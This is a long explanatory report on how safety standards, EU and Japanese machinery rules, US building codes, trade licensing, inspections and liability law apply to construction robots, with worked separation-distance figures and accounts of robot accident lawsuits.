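Robots that drive around need other standards. The United States has ANSI/RIA R15.08 for industrial mobile robots. ISO's international equivalent was still a working draft in June 2026. The draft defines an industrial environment as a workplace where the public is "excluded or restricted from access". A fenced building site seems to meet that definition, so the finished standard could apply to a robot that marks floors or photographs progress.

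ISO 17757 fits a changing site best because it is a standard for earthmoving and mining. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines and the positioning, communication and control systems they depend on. Machines run autonomously only inside a designated operating zone, and the site operator controls who enters. The zone can move as the work moves, provided someone updates the machines, moves the barriers and tells the people on site. That is easier in a mine, where one company usually runs everything and a haul road may last for years, than on a construction site, where a dozen firms may need to know about a boundary that moves every week.

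Humanoids and four-legged robots have no finished industrial standard of their own. In the proposal for one, ISO noted that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance themselves, and that the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial settings. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft, with more rounds of review to come.

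Stopping doesn't necessarily make a humanoid robot safe. An arm on a fixed base stays in place when the power goes off, but a humanoid may fall, possibly onto the person it stopped to protect. Even when finished, the standard will not cover hazards from extreme climates, underground use or some dangerous loads, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, the entry for the project by DIN, the German standards body. It would therefore apply to a humanoid in a half-finished office but not to one in a tunnel.

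### The separation formula

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap between a person and a moving machine that still lets the machine stop before contact. It adds together everything that can close the gap before the machine is at a standstill:

$$S = v_p(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + B + C$$

The first term is the distance the person covers, at speed $v_p$, while the robot reacts (for a time $t_r$) and brakes (for a time $t_b$). The second is the distance the robot travels, at speed $v_r$, before it starts to brake. $B$ is the robot's braking distance, and $C$ allows for a person's reach and for sensor error.

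Suppose a person walks towards a small robot at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed that safety standards normally assume. The robot, moving towards the person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and another 0.7 seconds to brake. In that second the person covers 1.6 metres and the robot covers 0.65 metres, 0.3 before braking and 0.35 while braking. Adding 0.4 metres for reach and sensor error brings the safe distance to 2.65 metres. A circle with that radius covers about 22 square metres, ignoring the size of the robot itself.

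The person's walking accounts for 60 percent of that distance. Better brakes reduce the distance both by shortening the robot's travel and by giving the person less time to approach. The robot's speed also has a large effect, as the table shows for the same robot and brakes. The last row applies to a humanoid 1.3 metres tall, about the height of the Tilbury Douglas robot, that could fall its full length towards the person.

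| Case | Separation distance | Area kept clear |
|---|---|---|
| Robot at 0.5 m/s | 1.68 m | 9 m² |
| Robot at 1 m/s | 2.65 m | 22 m² |
| Robot at 2 m/s | 5.12 m | 82 m² |
| Humanoid at 1 m/s that may fall | 3.95 m | 49 m² |

Large machines need far more room. The bucket of a 20-tonne excavator can reach almost 10 metres from the centre of the machine. If the excavator could swing in any direction and needed the same 2.65 metres beyond its reach, the clear area would be about 500 square metres.

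### Shared space and people-free zones

The robot stops working whenever someone walks into the circle. If people enter 20 times an hour and each stop lasts 30 seconds, the robot loses ten minutes of working time per hour.

Most of that loss comes from restarting. A person walking straight through the middle of the circle is inside it for little more than three seconds. If the robot resumed automatically two seconds after the person left, the same 20 entries would stop it for about 3 percent of the hour. The contractor may gain more from a quick restart than from a smaller circle, but it has to be sure that the person has gone. The European Union generally requires a person to deliberately restart a machine after it stops, with an exception for automatic operation that creates no hazard.

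In a corridor two metres wide, the robot's safety circle fills the whole width for about five metres, so nobody can get past while the robot works. Braga, Tahir and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic deployment on construction sites*, tested a small four-wheeled robot on sites of the Canadian contractor Pomerleau. One was a hospital floor with long, narrow corridors, where workers sometimes crossed the robot's path. The robot navigated by itself and stopped when it detected anything too close, but one team member still walked beside it with a laptop and another held a remote control.

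Braga and colleagues also interviewed Canadian companies and reported that regulations require remote control of ground robots when workers are on site, but they cite no specific provision. The Quebec safety code they discuss has rules for self-propelled vehicles, including one requiring a horn within the driver's reach. Firms may have concluded from these rules that a robot needs someone to act as its driver.

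More robots on the same floor would cause further stoppages. ForConstructionPros' *Rethinking Construction Safety in the Age of Robotics and Physical AI* warns that machines from different makers may stop for one another needlessly, or collide, unless they have a common way to coordinate their use of space. The article recommends wearable wireless stop buttons for workers and an independent site-wide safety system. It gives a vendor's view and has no data on how often needless stops occur, but the problem is plausible for any contractor that rents robots from several suppliers.

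A people-free zone avoids most of these interruptions. The robot can run at full speed, and the contractor only has to prove that nobody can get in unnoticed, which is much easier than proving that the robot will recognise every person in every posture. If someone has to enter twice in a ten-hour shift, for half an hour each time, the robot loses a tenth of the shift, compared with a sixth in the shared-space example.

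Other trades bear the cost when an area is closed for a robot. If a crew of four electricians has nowhere else to work, closing their floor for a shift wastes 40 hours of labour, far more than the robot would have lost by stopping for them. Closing an area costs little at night, or during earthworks before the other trades arrive, but it becomes expensive late in a project, when several finishing crews need the same rooms. Indoor robots can share space with workers if they are slow and light, but excavators hardly can, so a contractor will probably use both closed and shared areas on the same project.

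### Certification in the European Union

The European Union regulates a machine before its first sale or use. The maker must show that the machine meets a list of health and safety requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE marking. Member states may not then block its sale on grounds that the regulation covers, but they can still make rules to protect the workers who use it. The contractor remains responsible for using a CE-marked robot safely on each site.

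Makers assess most machines themselves. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, may be required only for products on two lists in the regulation. Excavators are on neither. One list includes protective devices that detect people. Their makers may assess them internally if they follow officially recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body must take part. Products on the other list always need a notified body. They include safety components that rely on machine learning to protect people and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". Machines with such systems built in are also on that list, but the notified body assesses only those systems, not the whole machine.

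The need for a notified body depends on whether the learned software protects people. An excavator's maker may need one for a neural network that detects people and triggers the brakes, but not for one that plans the digging. The regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland, and a British government memorandum in the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from its Department for the Economy puts automation, convenience and performance features outside the safety category. The government expects relatively few machines to meet the EU's threshold for high-risk AI at present. Autonomous excavators that work in the same area as people could well be among them.

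It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before the machine is sold. Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the behaviour evolved during training, and concludes that most machine-learning components will need the enhanced safety requirements. Intertek sells testing services, so it would gain from this broad reading. Limiting the term to systems that keep learning after sale seems closer to its ordinary meaning. The regulation also requires makers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life, which makes most sense for a system that keeps learning. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, but IBF Solutions cautions that the draft chapters released so far may still change.

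A maker can avoid the question by using an ordinary laser scanner or radar with fixed rules to stop the robot, and machine learning only for the work itself. The robot would then probably stop more often, because a simple scanner can't tell a person from a pile of gravel. A maker that wants fewer false stops may have to accept an outside assessment.

The regulation has separate requirements for autonomous mobile machinery. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both. Where relevant, it must also have a remote supervisory function and be unable to operate when that function is off. The supervisor must receive alerts and a complete picture of the machine's movement and working area, but may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. A technician would need a separate remote-control mode to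 dig from another location. The European Union sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor, so the limit depends on how many one person can properly follow. US federal construction rules have no equivalent supervision requirement for excavators.

### Software updates and the January 2027 date

Robot companies change their software often, but most updates will not be "substantial modifications" that require a new assessment. A change counts as one only if the maker did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Anyone who makes such a change professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine, including its assessment, and may be more exposed to claims under EU product liability law.

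If a contractor doubled its robot's speed without the maker's approval, the change might meet this definition, but an update from the maker that improves digging accuracy would not. At double the speed, the robot in the example above would need 82 square metres kept clear instead of 22. If its scanner's range were too short to cover that area, the contractor would have to add another scanner and alter the safety controls. A firm that fits an autonomy kit to a used excavator faces a similar problem, and would probably legally become the manufacturer of an autonomous machine.

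The maker's planned updates must still keep the machine within the requirements. If a notified body has approved a particular design, the maker must go back to that body with any changes that could affect the approval, which would be awkward for a company that retrains its person detector every month. The regulation also allows a notified body to approve the maker's whole quality system, which is probably better for software that changes often.

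The machine must log any safety software loaded after sale and keep that record for five years. It must keep data on the safety decisions of autonomous systems for one year. Both records are meant to show authorities that the machine complies. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* points out that machines will have to log even authorised changes to their software.

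The EU Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027. A July 2026 amendment left that date unchanged but moved the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in machines into machinery law, where they must apply by 2 August 2028. In most cases this should spare manufacturers a second assessment under the AI Act. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists every change up to late July, and none postpones the regulation. *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, gives the same January date, as did Interempresas on 3 November.

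Some of the supporting standards are late. In January, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions because the relevant standards were not due until late 2026. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the regulation also had no recognised standards for AI in August, although makers may use standards for the AI Act in the meantime. Without a recognised standard, a maker has to build its own case that the machine is safe, which takes longer.

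Machines first sold under the old rules before 20 January may stay on the market. A member state can also allow a machine into use before a notified body has assessed it, but only after the EU has declared an internal market emergency and designated the machine as crisis-relevant. A wish to build faster would probably not justify such a declaration.

### Japan's site rules

Japan's rules for autonomous construction machines concentrate on the layout of the site. The country's workplace safety ordinance already requires employers to keep workers out of places where a working construction machine could hit them, unless a guide directs the machine. The exception relies on a driver to follow the guide's signals, so it is of little use for a machine with no one in the cab.

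In 2024 Japan's infrastructure ministry published safety rules for automated construction. Under the basic arrangement, machines run autonomously in an area closed to people, and if someone has to go in, the machines stop first. The rules are guidance, but the ministry is a major client for dams, roads and river works, so contractors that want its projects have a strong reason to follow them. The approach suits large earthworks such as those at the Naruse dam in northern Japan, where the contractor Kajima has run driverless dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers overseen by a small team in a control room.

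A European maker can choose person detection instead of a closed zone if its risk assessment supports that, and a US contractor can choose any arrangement that satisfies its general duty. Japan's starting point is stricter about people near the robot, but it requires less evidence because the contractor doesn't have to show that a neural network will recognise everyone. It also gives contractors a common plan to copy, which US firms lack.

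These rules are less useful for indoor robots in Japan. The safety ordinance requires a fence or similar barrier around industrial robot arms where contact could endanger workers, but since 2013 the labour ministry has accepted a risk assessment showing that people can work safely beside the arm. A contractor that wants to use a drywall robot on a busy floor must therefore make much the same safety case as in Europe or the United States.

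## Building codes, trade licences and inspections

Even if a robot is safe to work beside, the local authority must still approve what it builds. Building codes cover the finished work, licence laws cover who may do or supervise it, and inspection rules cover when the next stage may start.

A robot that hangs standard drywall with standard screws can meet the building code as easily as a carpenter can. It usually needs no licensed worker, because states rarely license individual drywall installers. Only the inspection rules are likely to delay it.

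### Model codes and local adoption

Most US building codes are based on model codes. The International Code Council (ICC), a nonprofit association, writes the International Building Code and a separate residential code for houses. The National Fire Protection Association writes the National Electrical Code. A model code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, often with changes. Texas, for example, adopts each new edition of the electrical code every three years and lets cities add their own amendments, under the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 1305. Electricians*.

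Robot makers face similarly worded inspection rules across the country, but thousands of local departments apply them. For example, *Inspections Required* (2021), from the small city of Kingsville, Texas, and *Subsection 110.6* of the Code of Massachusetts Regulations contain the same sentence, which bars work beyond each inspection point until the building official approves.

### One wall from permit to occupancy

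The table follows an interior wall with cables and water pipes in an ordinary new house.

| Stage | What must happen before work continues | People the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | The building department approves the drawings | Building official, sometimes a licensed architect or engineer |
| Foundation and buried pipes | An inspector sees them before anyone covers them | Licensed plumber, inspector |
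| Wall framing | The crew may go straight on to pipes and cables | Usually no licensed worker |
| Pipes and cables in the open wall | Inspectors approve the "rough" plumbing and electrical work | Licensed plumber, licensed electrician, inspector |
| Frame inspection | An inspector approves the frame | Inspector |
| Insulation and drywall | An inspector may check the insulation and, in fire-rated walls, the boards before taping | Inspector |
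| Final inspections | The building official approves the house for use | Inspectors, building official |

Under the residential code text in eCode360's *R109.1 Types of inspections*, the inspector checks framing only after the roof and bracing are in place and the rough plumbing, mechanical and electrical work has passed. Even if a robot framed every wall in a day, the framing could not be approved until the plumbers and electricians had finished their rough work. The Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety also requires an inspection before anyone conceals work, and the permit holder must tell the inspector when the work is ready.

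Kingsville lists 14 inspections for electrical, plumbing and gas work alone, though few houses would need all of them. Larger buildings have more. The Utah State Board of Education's list of inspections under the 2015 International Building Code includes gypsum board, the sealing of holes through fire-resistant walls, and "special inspections" of critical work.

Failing an inspection can also mean more rework when a robot builds the walls, because a mistake in its program may recur in every wall before the inspector sees any of them. The contractor has to correct all the affected walls before covering them. It would be sensible to request an early inspection of the first finished wall before the robot builds the rest.

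### May an electrician direct robots?

Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.28.161*, "no person" may work in the electrical construction trade without a certificate of competency. A robot can't hold one, and the section doesn't mention machines. If the robot counts as a tool, like a powered cable puller, the electrician who sets it up and checks the result is doing the electrical work, and nothing in the section limits how many tools one electrician may use. That reading seems right for an attended robot but weak if the robot wires a floor overnight while the electrician is at home, because an inspector could reasonably conclude that nobody with a certificate did the work.

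Washington also limits the number of trainees per electrician. Each journey-level electrician, meaning one who has completed training, may normally have only one uncertified person on a site. The limit is two for specialty work and four for students in certain school programs. A certified electrician must be on the same site for at least 75 percent of each working day.

These ratios apply to "individuals", so they don't cap the number of robots, but they could easily include the robot's technician. A technician who does electrical work without being an electrician would need a training certificate and would take up a trainee's place. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *WAC 296-46B-942 Training certificate required* (2025) requires trainees to wear the certificate visibly. The simplest solution is to teach an electrician to run the robot.

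Texas defines electrical work as any labour or material used to install, maintain or extend a wiring system, but its ban on unlicensed work applies to "a person or business". A licensed contractor whose robots pull cable may therefore have a better case than one in Washington. An electrical contractor needs at least one master electrician, who can generally serve only that contractor. The licensing provisions set no ratio of workers or robots to electricians, but they don't expressly allow a robot to take a journeyman's place.

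California defines electricians more narrowly. A bulletin from the Contractors State License Board quotes the state labor code, which defines them as "all persons who engage in the connection of electrical devices" for electrical contractors. A robot that mounted the conduit and left every connection to an electrician would raise fewer licensing questions under that wording. Plumbing licences pose much the same problem, and a contractor can often divide plumbing work in the same way.

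The number of robots one electrician can direct matters most if the country wants to build much faster. Texas requires 8,000 hours of supervised work, about four years full-time, to become a journeyman electrician and 12,000 hours to become a master. If each robot needs its own electrician, the supply of electricians will limit the number of robots for years, but robots could relieve the shortage if one electrician can direct five of them.

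### Dividing the task

Contractors already divide electrical jobs between robots and people. Rosendin, a large electrical contractor, uses a robotic arm to place solar panels to within half an inch, and two workers then fasten and wire them. The crew can stay small because lifting is most of the labour. Associated Construction Publications quotes the company as saying that the robot and two people install 350 to 400 panels in an eight-hour shift, while three or four people working by hand install 100 to 120 on a good day. By the company's figures, each worker installs roughly four to eight times as many panels with the robot. Engineering News-Record's *Rosendin Electric Deploys Custom Robots to Install Solar Panels* reports that the robots had a year of successful trials on working sites.

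States differ over which parts of solar panel installation require an electrician. The Hawaii Board of Electricians and Plumbers' *Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (2014) requires a licensed electrician for wiring, grounding and the connection to the meter, which leaves the lifting open to others. Grounding includes fitting special washers that connect the metal parts electrically. A robot that only places panels in Hawaii would therefore not be doing an electrician's work, but one that also bolts them down with those washers would. In Massachusetts, the state board reserved the whole installation for licensed electricians and properly supervised apprentices, according to an article by an electrical contractor in the New England Real Estate Journal. Even a robot that only places panels might need an electrician beside it there.

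### Certified installers and special inspectors

An adhesive anchor is a steel rod glued into a hole in concrete, often to hang something from a ceiling. The American Concrete Institute (ACI) writes the structural concrete code that most US building codes rely on. The code requires "personnel certified by an applicable certification program" to install adhesive anchors that are horizontal or point upwards and carry a constant pull. Construction Canada's *Advancing concrete anchor installation standards* describes the same requirement in Canada.

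A certified installer could probably use a robot to drill the holes and inject the glue, since the rule doesn't require the installer to hold the tool. The rule also doesn't limit how many robots one installer can operate, but an installer answering alarms from ten robots on different floors would hardly be performing the installation.

The inspection requirement is likely to set a tighter limit. A special inspector is a qualified person, independent of the contractor, who checks work that the structure's safety depends on. The engineering firm Froehling & Robertson says the International Building Code requires continuous special inspection of these overhead and horizontal anchors, so an inspector has to be present while they are being installed. One inspector might be able to watch two robots on the same ceiling, but robots working on ten floors at once would need ten inspectors, and a night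 shift would also need an inspector on site.

Mechanical anchors, which grip the concrete without glue, avoid the certification rule and usually need only periodic inspection, so ceiling-drilling robots can still do a good deal of work. Rogers-O'Brien Construction's *Hilti Jaibot Pilot Summary* reports that one operator ran the Jaibot and that the contractor saved about two weeks because drilling could start before the crew poured the ground-floor slab. The other trades had to settle their anchor positions earlier than usual.

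### Welding operators

Welding standards already cover machine welding. Structure magazine (2006) distinguishes a welder, who makes the weld, from a welding operator, who runs automatic, mechanized or robotic equipment. It defines automatic equipment as needing only occasional observation or none, so one operator could run several robots unless the contract or the engineer requires closer attention.

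The American Welding Society's *Specification for Welding Procedure and Performance Qualification* (2026) covers both welders and welding operators. The society's *Specification for the Qualification of Robotic Arc Welding Personnel* (2025) adds three grades of robotic welding staff: associate technician, technician and engineer. The operator has to demonstrate skill with the equipment but doesn't have to weld by hand.

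Local programs can be narrower. The Washington Association of Building Officials' *Welder and Welding Operator Performance Qualification Standard* (2023) certifies welding operators only in submerged arc welding, in which a layer of powder covers the arc. Many welding robots use gas metal arc welding, which feeds a wire through a stream of shielding gas. The association certifies people to do this by hand but offers no operator certificate for it, so a contractor with such a robot would have to ask the building official or the project's engineer to accept another qualification. The gap is small, and the association could close it in the standard's next edition, but it could still delay the first such robot on a Washington site.

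### Getting a new method approved

A robot that produces ordinary work needs no special approval under the building code. If the product itself is new, there are three ways to get it accepted.

The contractor can ask the building official to approve an alternative method. Under the model code, the official should approve it if it meets the code's intent and is at least equal to the usual method in strength, fire resistance, durability and safety. Approval can come quickly for one building if the official is willing, but other cities don't have to accept it.

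A manufacturer can instead pay for an evaluation report. A technical body tests the product against published criteria, and the manufacturer shows the report to officials everywhere. ICC-ES, the evaluation arm of the International Code Council, says the local regulator always has the final decision. A report can also impose its own conditions. One from IAPMO Uniform ES, another evaluation service, covers an anchor adhesive and repeats the requirement for certified installers. To use a robot without a certified installer, a contractor would need the official to accept a departure from both the report and the concrete code.

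A published standard is the most durable solution, because states and cities can write it into their codes. It is also the slowest.

### Eight years of 3D-printed walls

A construction 3D printer builds a wall by laying strips of a concrete-like material on top of one another. In March 2018, the Texas company ICON and the charity New Story unveiled a small printed house in Austin that had a city building permit, although the codes of the time had no provisions for such walls. The International Code Council's *Keeping pace with advances in 3D automated construction technology* describes how ICC-ES worked with a printing company on a way to show that one-storey houses complied with the codes. The resulting criteria, AC509, let printing companies seek evaluation reports. ICON later obtained approval for its own wall system and said it had led changes to the criteria. The 2021 model residential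 code added an appendix on printed buildings, which applies only where a state or city adopts it.

The full standard, ICC 1150, took longer. The International Code Council's *3D Automated Construction Technology for 3D Concrete Walls Consensus Committee* dates the call for committee members to January 2023. The council appointed the committee that September, and Construction Dive reported that it approved a draft for public comment in October 2024. A third draft followed in September 2025. According to the council's *Advancing the Future of Construction* (2026), ICC 1150 became an American National Standard on July 15, 2026.

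The standard came more than eight years after the Austin house and almost three years after the council appointed the committee. Companies could print houses in the meantime, but they had to persuade officials project by project or pay for an evaluation. The standard binds only the places that adopt it, although officials elsewhere can use it to judge a proposal.

The September 2025 draft, *Standard for Automated Construction Technology for 3D Printing Walls*, illustrates what approval involves. Before construction, the company prints at least two test pieces, each 17 layers high, with the printer and mix it plans to use. It stops partway up for at least eight hours to test how well fresh material bonds to a layer that has hardened overnight. It needs further tests if the weather on site differs too much from that on the test days, for example if the temperature differs by more than 20°F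 (11°C).

The company must repeat the site tests every year, or sooner if it makes a "substantive change" to the material or the printing system. A software update that alters the speed or path of the nozzle could well count as a substantive change, but an update to the operator's screen shouldn't. For a company that updates its software every few weeks, this distinction could affect how often it must retest more than the yearly requirement does.

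A special inspector checks the printer and mix at the start of the job and the walls at least once a day during printing. The testing and inspection chapter does not require the operator to hold a licence or pass an exam, and does not limit how many printers one person can run. It relies on tests of the machine and the wall, much as a factory does, and could be a model for rules on other robots.

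The draft barred printed walls that resist sideways forces from places with more than a low earthquake risk, including most of California. The council describes the published version as covering "limited seismic loading". This limit reflects a gap in the evidence about how the walls behave in an earthquake, which licensing and inspections cannot fill.

Established builders don't appear to have caused the delay. The 12-member committee listed in the draft included ICON, another printing company, a maker of concrete mixes and four government regulators, but no union and no association of bricklayers or block makers. Eight years is a poor guide to how long approval would take for robots that drill, paint or hang drywall, since they use materials the code already covers.

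### Permit and inspection waits

Permits can take far longer than inspections. California's housing department found in 2023 that San Francisco took an average of 605 days to issue building permits for housing projects that already had planning approval, the longest average in the state. Most places are much quicker. Inspectors usually come within days, and many departments aim for the next working day, but even short waits add up on a fast schedule with a dozen hold points.

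Federal permitting reform won't do much about local requirements. Spaulding (2026), in *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*, reported in December that a bill changing federal reviews, project approvals and rules for power lines was on its way to the president. The bill may help a large energy project start sooner, but the city still has to inspect the wiring.

Outside inspectors can shorten the wait for inspections. The code text in *Required Inspections*, from the City of Tontitown, Arkansas, lets the building official accept reports from approved agencies that are qualified and reliable. Since 2023, Texas has let builders use qualified outsiders when a city is more than 15 days late with a required review or inspection. A contractor could have such an inspector on site all day to keep pace with the robot. But an inspector who depends on the contractor for future jobs may be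 reluctant to fail its work, so the official's power to refuse an agency matters.

Some departments also inspect by live video. A worker walks through the building with a phone while the inspector watches and asks to see particular details. The International Code Council published guidance on this in 2020, when the pandemic kept many inspectors away from sites. A four-legged robot like the ones McLaren uses could carry the camera. Video saves travel time, which helps most on remote sites, but the inspector can't tug on a cable or look behind a pipe, and has to be sure the picture shows the right wall.

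A robot could supply better evidence than video by recording the position of every screw and the pressure in every pipe. An official may consider such records, but under the ordinary inspection rules the official still decides whether to approve the work. Departments will probably want to compare the records with their own findings on many walls before relying on them.

### Modules inspected in the factory

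A module is a finished section of a building, such as a bathroom or half a house, that arrives by truck. Its walls are often already closed, so a local inspector can't see the pipes and cables without cutting into it. They therefore have to be inspected in the factory. One local code, hosted by American Legal Publishing, allows the local department to inspect assemblies at the factory or use a recognised inspection organisation. In many states, an approved agency checks and labels the module. The local inspector then checks the foundation, the joints between modules and the connections to water and power.

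Licence laws can be looser in factories too. Texas exempts electrical work on modular buildings from its electrician law if a manufacturer or installer does the work within the scope of its own licence. The exemption doesn't cover the cables that bring power into the building. The Maine Legislature's *Title 32, §1201-A. Exceptions to Licensing Requirements* exempts manufacturing plants and their regular employees when they install wiring as part of making electrical equipment.

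A robot that wires walls would therefore face fewer legal obstacles in a Texas module factory than in a house across the street. The factory can keep its inspector nearby, fence off the robot, and test one design thoroughly before repeating it. If site rules stay the same while robots improve, builders will have more reason to move work into factories. However, transport limits module size, and unions sometimes object to preassembled parts.

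### Public safety or protection for the trades?

Hold points have a clear safety purpose, because nobody can see a damaged cable or an unsealed hole in a fire wall once the boards are up. They make other trades wait, but no trade gains work from the delay.

Good evidence also supports the certificate for anchor installers. *Assuring Quality Adhesive Anchor Installations in the Americas* (Morrison, Meinheit and Anderson, 2017) traces it to an accident in July 2006, when 26 tons of concrete ceiling panels fell on a car in a Boston road tunnel, killing a woman and injuring her husband. Federal investigators mainly blamed an adhesive that slowly gave way under constant load, but they also found poor installation. The adhesive had voids around 19 of the 20 failed anchors and around 62 of the 65 anchors investigators removed from other parts of the tunnel.

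ACI then tried its new exam on 35 people whose employers had identified them as anchor installers. Eighty percent failed the practical test and 30 percent failed the written one. The participants complained that they couldn't practise with the equipment, so the results probably exaggerate how badly they worked with familiar products. But many failed because they hadn't read the instructions, which also matters when installing anchors in a real ceiling.

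In the overhead part of the test, installers inject adhesive into a tube they can't see. They pass if the deepest two-thirds contains no void larger than about 10 by 13 millimetres. A robot could take the same test. The evidence from Boston supports testing whatever installs the anchor, but it doesn't show that a robot that passes also needs a certified person present.

Safety and self-interest are harder to separate in electrical licensing. Bad wiring is hard for a customer to spot and can start a fire years later. Yet Texas lets people wire a home they own and live in, unless a city ordinance regulates the work. A homeowner's mistakes can burn down a house just as an unlicensed contractor's can, but homeowners don't compete with electricians for customers. Electricians, who know the work best but also gain if fewer people can do it, hold seven of the nine seats on the state board that advises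 on the trade's exams and licensing standards.

Hawaii's division of solar work supports the same conclusion. If the electrical danger lies in the wiring, the grounding and the meter connection, it is hard to see why Massachusetts required an electrician to place the panels. The New England Real Estate Journal article defended the Massachusetts rule by citing electricians' training, and said union electricians and their employers were ready to meet the demand. Accident rates from the two states would be better evidence for either side.

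A dispute in California shows how the boundaries between trade licences are set. In July 2021, the state's licensing board voted 11 to 3 to bar solar contractors without electrical licences from installing battery storage. Politico's *California agency sides with electrical unions in battery storage fight* (2021) described a years-long fight in which unions and other powerful groups lobbied the board, while solar advocates warned that the decision would hurt their industry. The board also had a plausible safety reason, because large batteries can catch fire.

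When the Contractors State License Board later proposed a regulation on the same two licences, it cited its authority to classify contractors in line with "established usage and procedures" in the construction business. That test favours the existing division of work, whether or not it is the safest. A contractor using a robot that frames a wall, runs the pipes and pulls the cables in one pass might need a licence for each of those trades.

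## Who is liable when a robot injures someone or damages the work

Fines and failed inspections usually cost a contractor far less than the private claims that follow a death or a large batch of faulty work. No reported judgment seems to exist yet on an autonomous construction robot, so lawyers must reason from cases about factory robots and ordinary construction machines. Liability also depends heavily on the contracts the firms signed before the robot arrived.

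### Workers' compensation after a death

Suppose again that an earthwork subcontractor's driverless excavator hits and kills an electrician who works for another subcontractor, while a technician at the robot company watches from another city. Workers' compensation, the insurance for work injuries, pays her family death benefits whoever was to blame. In return, the family usually can't sue her employer. In Michigan, an employer is generally liable for an employee's death only if it acted intentionally, according to Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*. Texas is unusual in letting private employers opt out of the system. Employees of firms that do so can sue them for negligence.

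Death benefits normally replace only part of the lost wages and pay nothing for suffering. This gives the family a strong reason to sue parties other than the employer, and the robot's maker is an obvious defendant.

The first known death caused by a robot occurred in January 1979. Robert Williams, a Ford worker in Michigan, had gone into a robotic storage area to investigate a malfunction when a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him, according to *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (Sullivan, 1987). His family said the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, as the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* recounts. A jury ordered the maker, Litton, to pay $10 million.

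Litton settled for less and tried to recover the money from Ford. It said Ford had promised to train its workers and keep them out of the area unless the lock-out system was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Levin (1989) reasoned that compensation law shielded Ford from liability for the injury, so Litton could recover only if Ford had expressly agreed to reimburse Litton. A robot company can therefore have to pay for its customer's carelessness as well as its own.

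### Claims against the other firms on site

The electrician's family can sue the other firms for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and causing harm as a result. If the earthwork firm had logged repeated near misses on the electricians' route and changed nothing, the family would have a good case. The robot company is legally responsible for its technician's work, so an alert that the technician ignored would count against the company.

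In most states, a general contractor is liable mainly for the parts of the work it controlled. Sending electricians past an excavator, or scheduling both crews in the same area, could make it liable. Some states treat a general contractor as the employer of its subcontractors' workers under workers' compensation law, which may give it an employer's protection from lawsuits by those workers.

The owner is usually further from these decisions. A firm that hires an independent contractor isn't normally liable for that contractor's operator, but there is an exception for inherently dangerous activities. The Kent County Circuit Court discussed both rules in *Summit Building Services, LLC v. Kirio's Roofing and Painting, Inc* (2021), a dispute over a crane load that wrecked roof trusses. The electrician's family could argue that digging with nobody in the cab is inherently dangerous, at least while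 such machines are new. That argument should weaken if the machines build a good safety record.

Damages can be very large. LexisNexis' *Laura Lopez v. Walker Engineering Inc* reports a $71.95 million verdict in April 2024, after a boom lift backed into and killed a man doing electrical work on a scissor lift.

Juries often divide the blame. After a skid-steer loader with a land-clearing attachment killed a man, a Texas jury assigned 44 percent to the operator and his employer, 25 percent to the attachment's maker, 21 percent to the victim and 10 percent to the dealer, Texas Lawbook reported. It assigned none to the loader's manufacturer. A contractor that fits one company's autonomy kit to another's excavator could expect a similar dispute over whether the kit or the excavator was at fault.

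According to Shook (2026), the law firm that defended the manufacturer, another jury found in June 2026 that the lack of an automatic system for detecting pedestrians did not make a truck defective. The jury put 85 percent of the blame for a pedestrian's death on the driver and his employer and 15 percent on the pedestrian, and awarded about $5.5 million.

With a driverless excavator, much of the liability a driver would have borne will probably move to the firm running the excavator and the company that designed its software. The truck's maker could present pedestrian detection as optional because a driver was supposed to be watching the road. A company selling a machine to work without a driver could hardly use that defence.

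### The death of Wanda Holbrook

A product liability claim concerns the machine itself. A design defect is an unreasonable danger in the product's design, so it affects every unit. In many states, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Failure to warn means the maker gave inadequate instructions or warnings about a risk it knew or should have known about. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove the maker was careless, although courts often judge designs and warnings by what was reasonable.

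The best-documented robot case of this kind is the suit over Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at the Ventra Ionia car parts plant in Michigan. The robots there worked in separate zones, and a worker entering one was supposed to press a button at its door and wait for a green light. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised walls to keep the others out. On July 7, 2015, a robot got stuck while reaching over a lowered wall into the next zone. Holbrook entered the stuck robot's zone and climbed over the wall to free it. Because she had not entered the second zone through its own door, that zone still had power. Its sensors then apparently registered a fixture as empty when it already held a part. A robot from a third zone came in with another part and crushed her head.

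Food Manufacturing's *Widower Sues Equipment Manufacturers* reports that the employer of a woman killed in an auto factory accident received a $7,000 safety fine. Her husband sued five other companies, and 12 News noted that he did not sue the employer. *Robot Maker Escapes Liability In Fatal Auto Factory Accident* (Queen, 2019) reports that one robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines was involved. FANUC, which had supplied robots for the line, left by agreement in June 2021.

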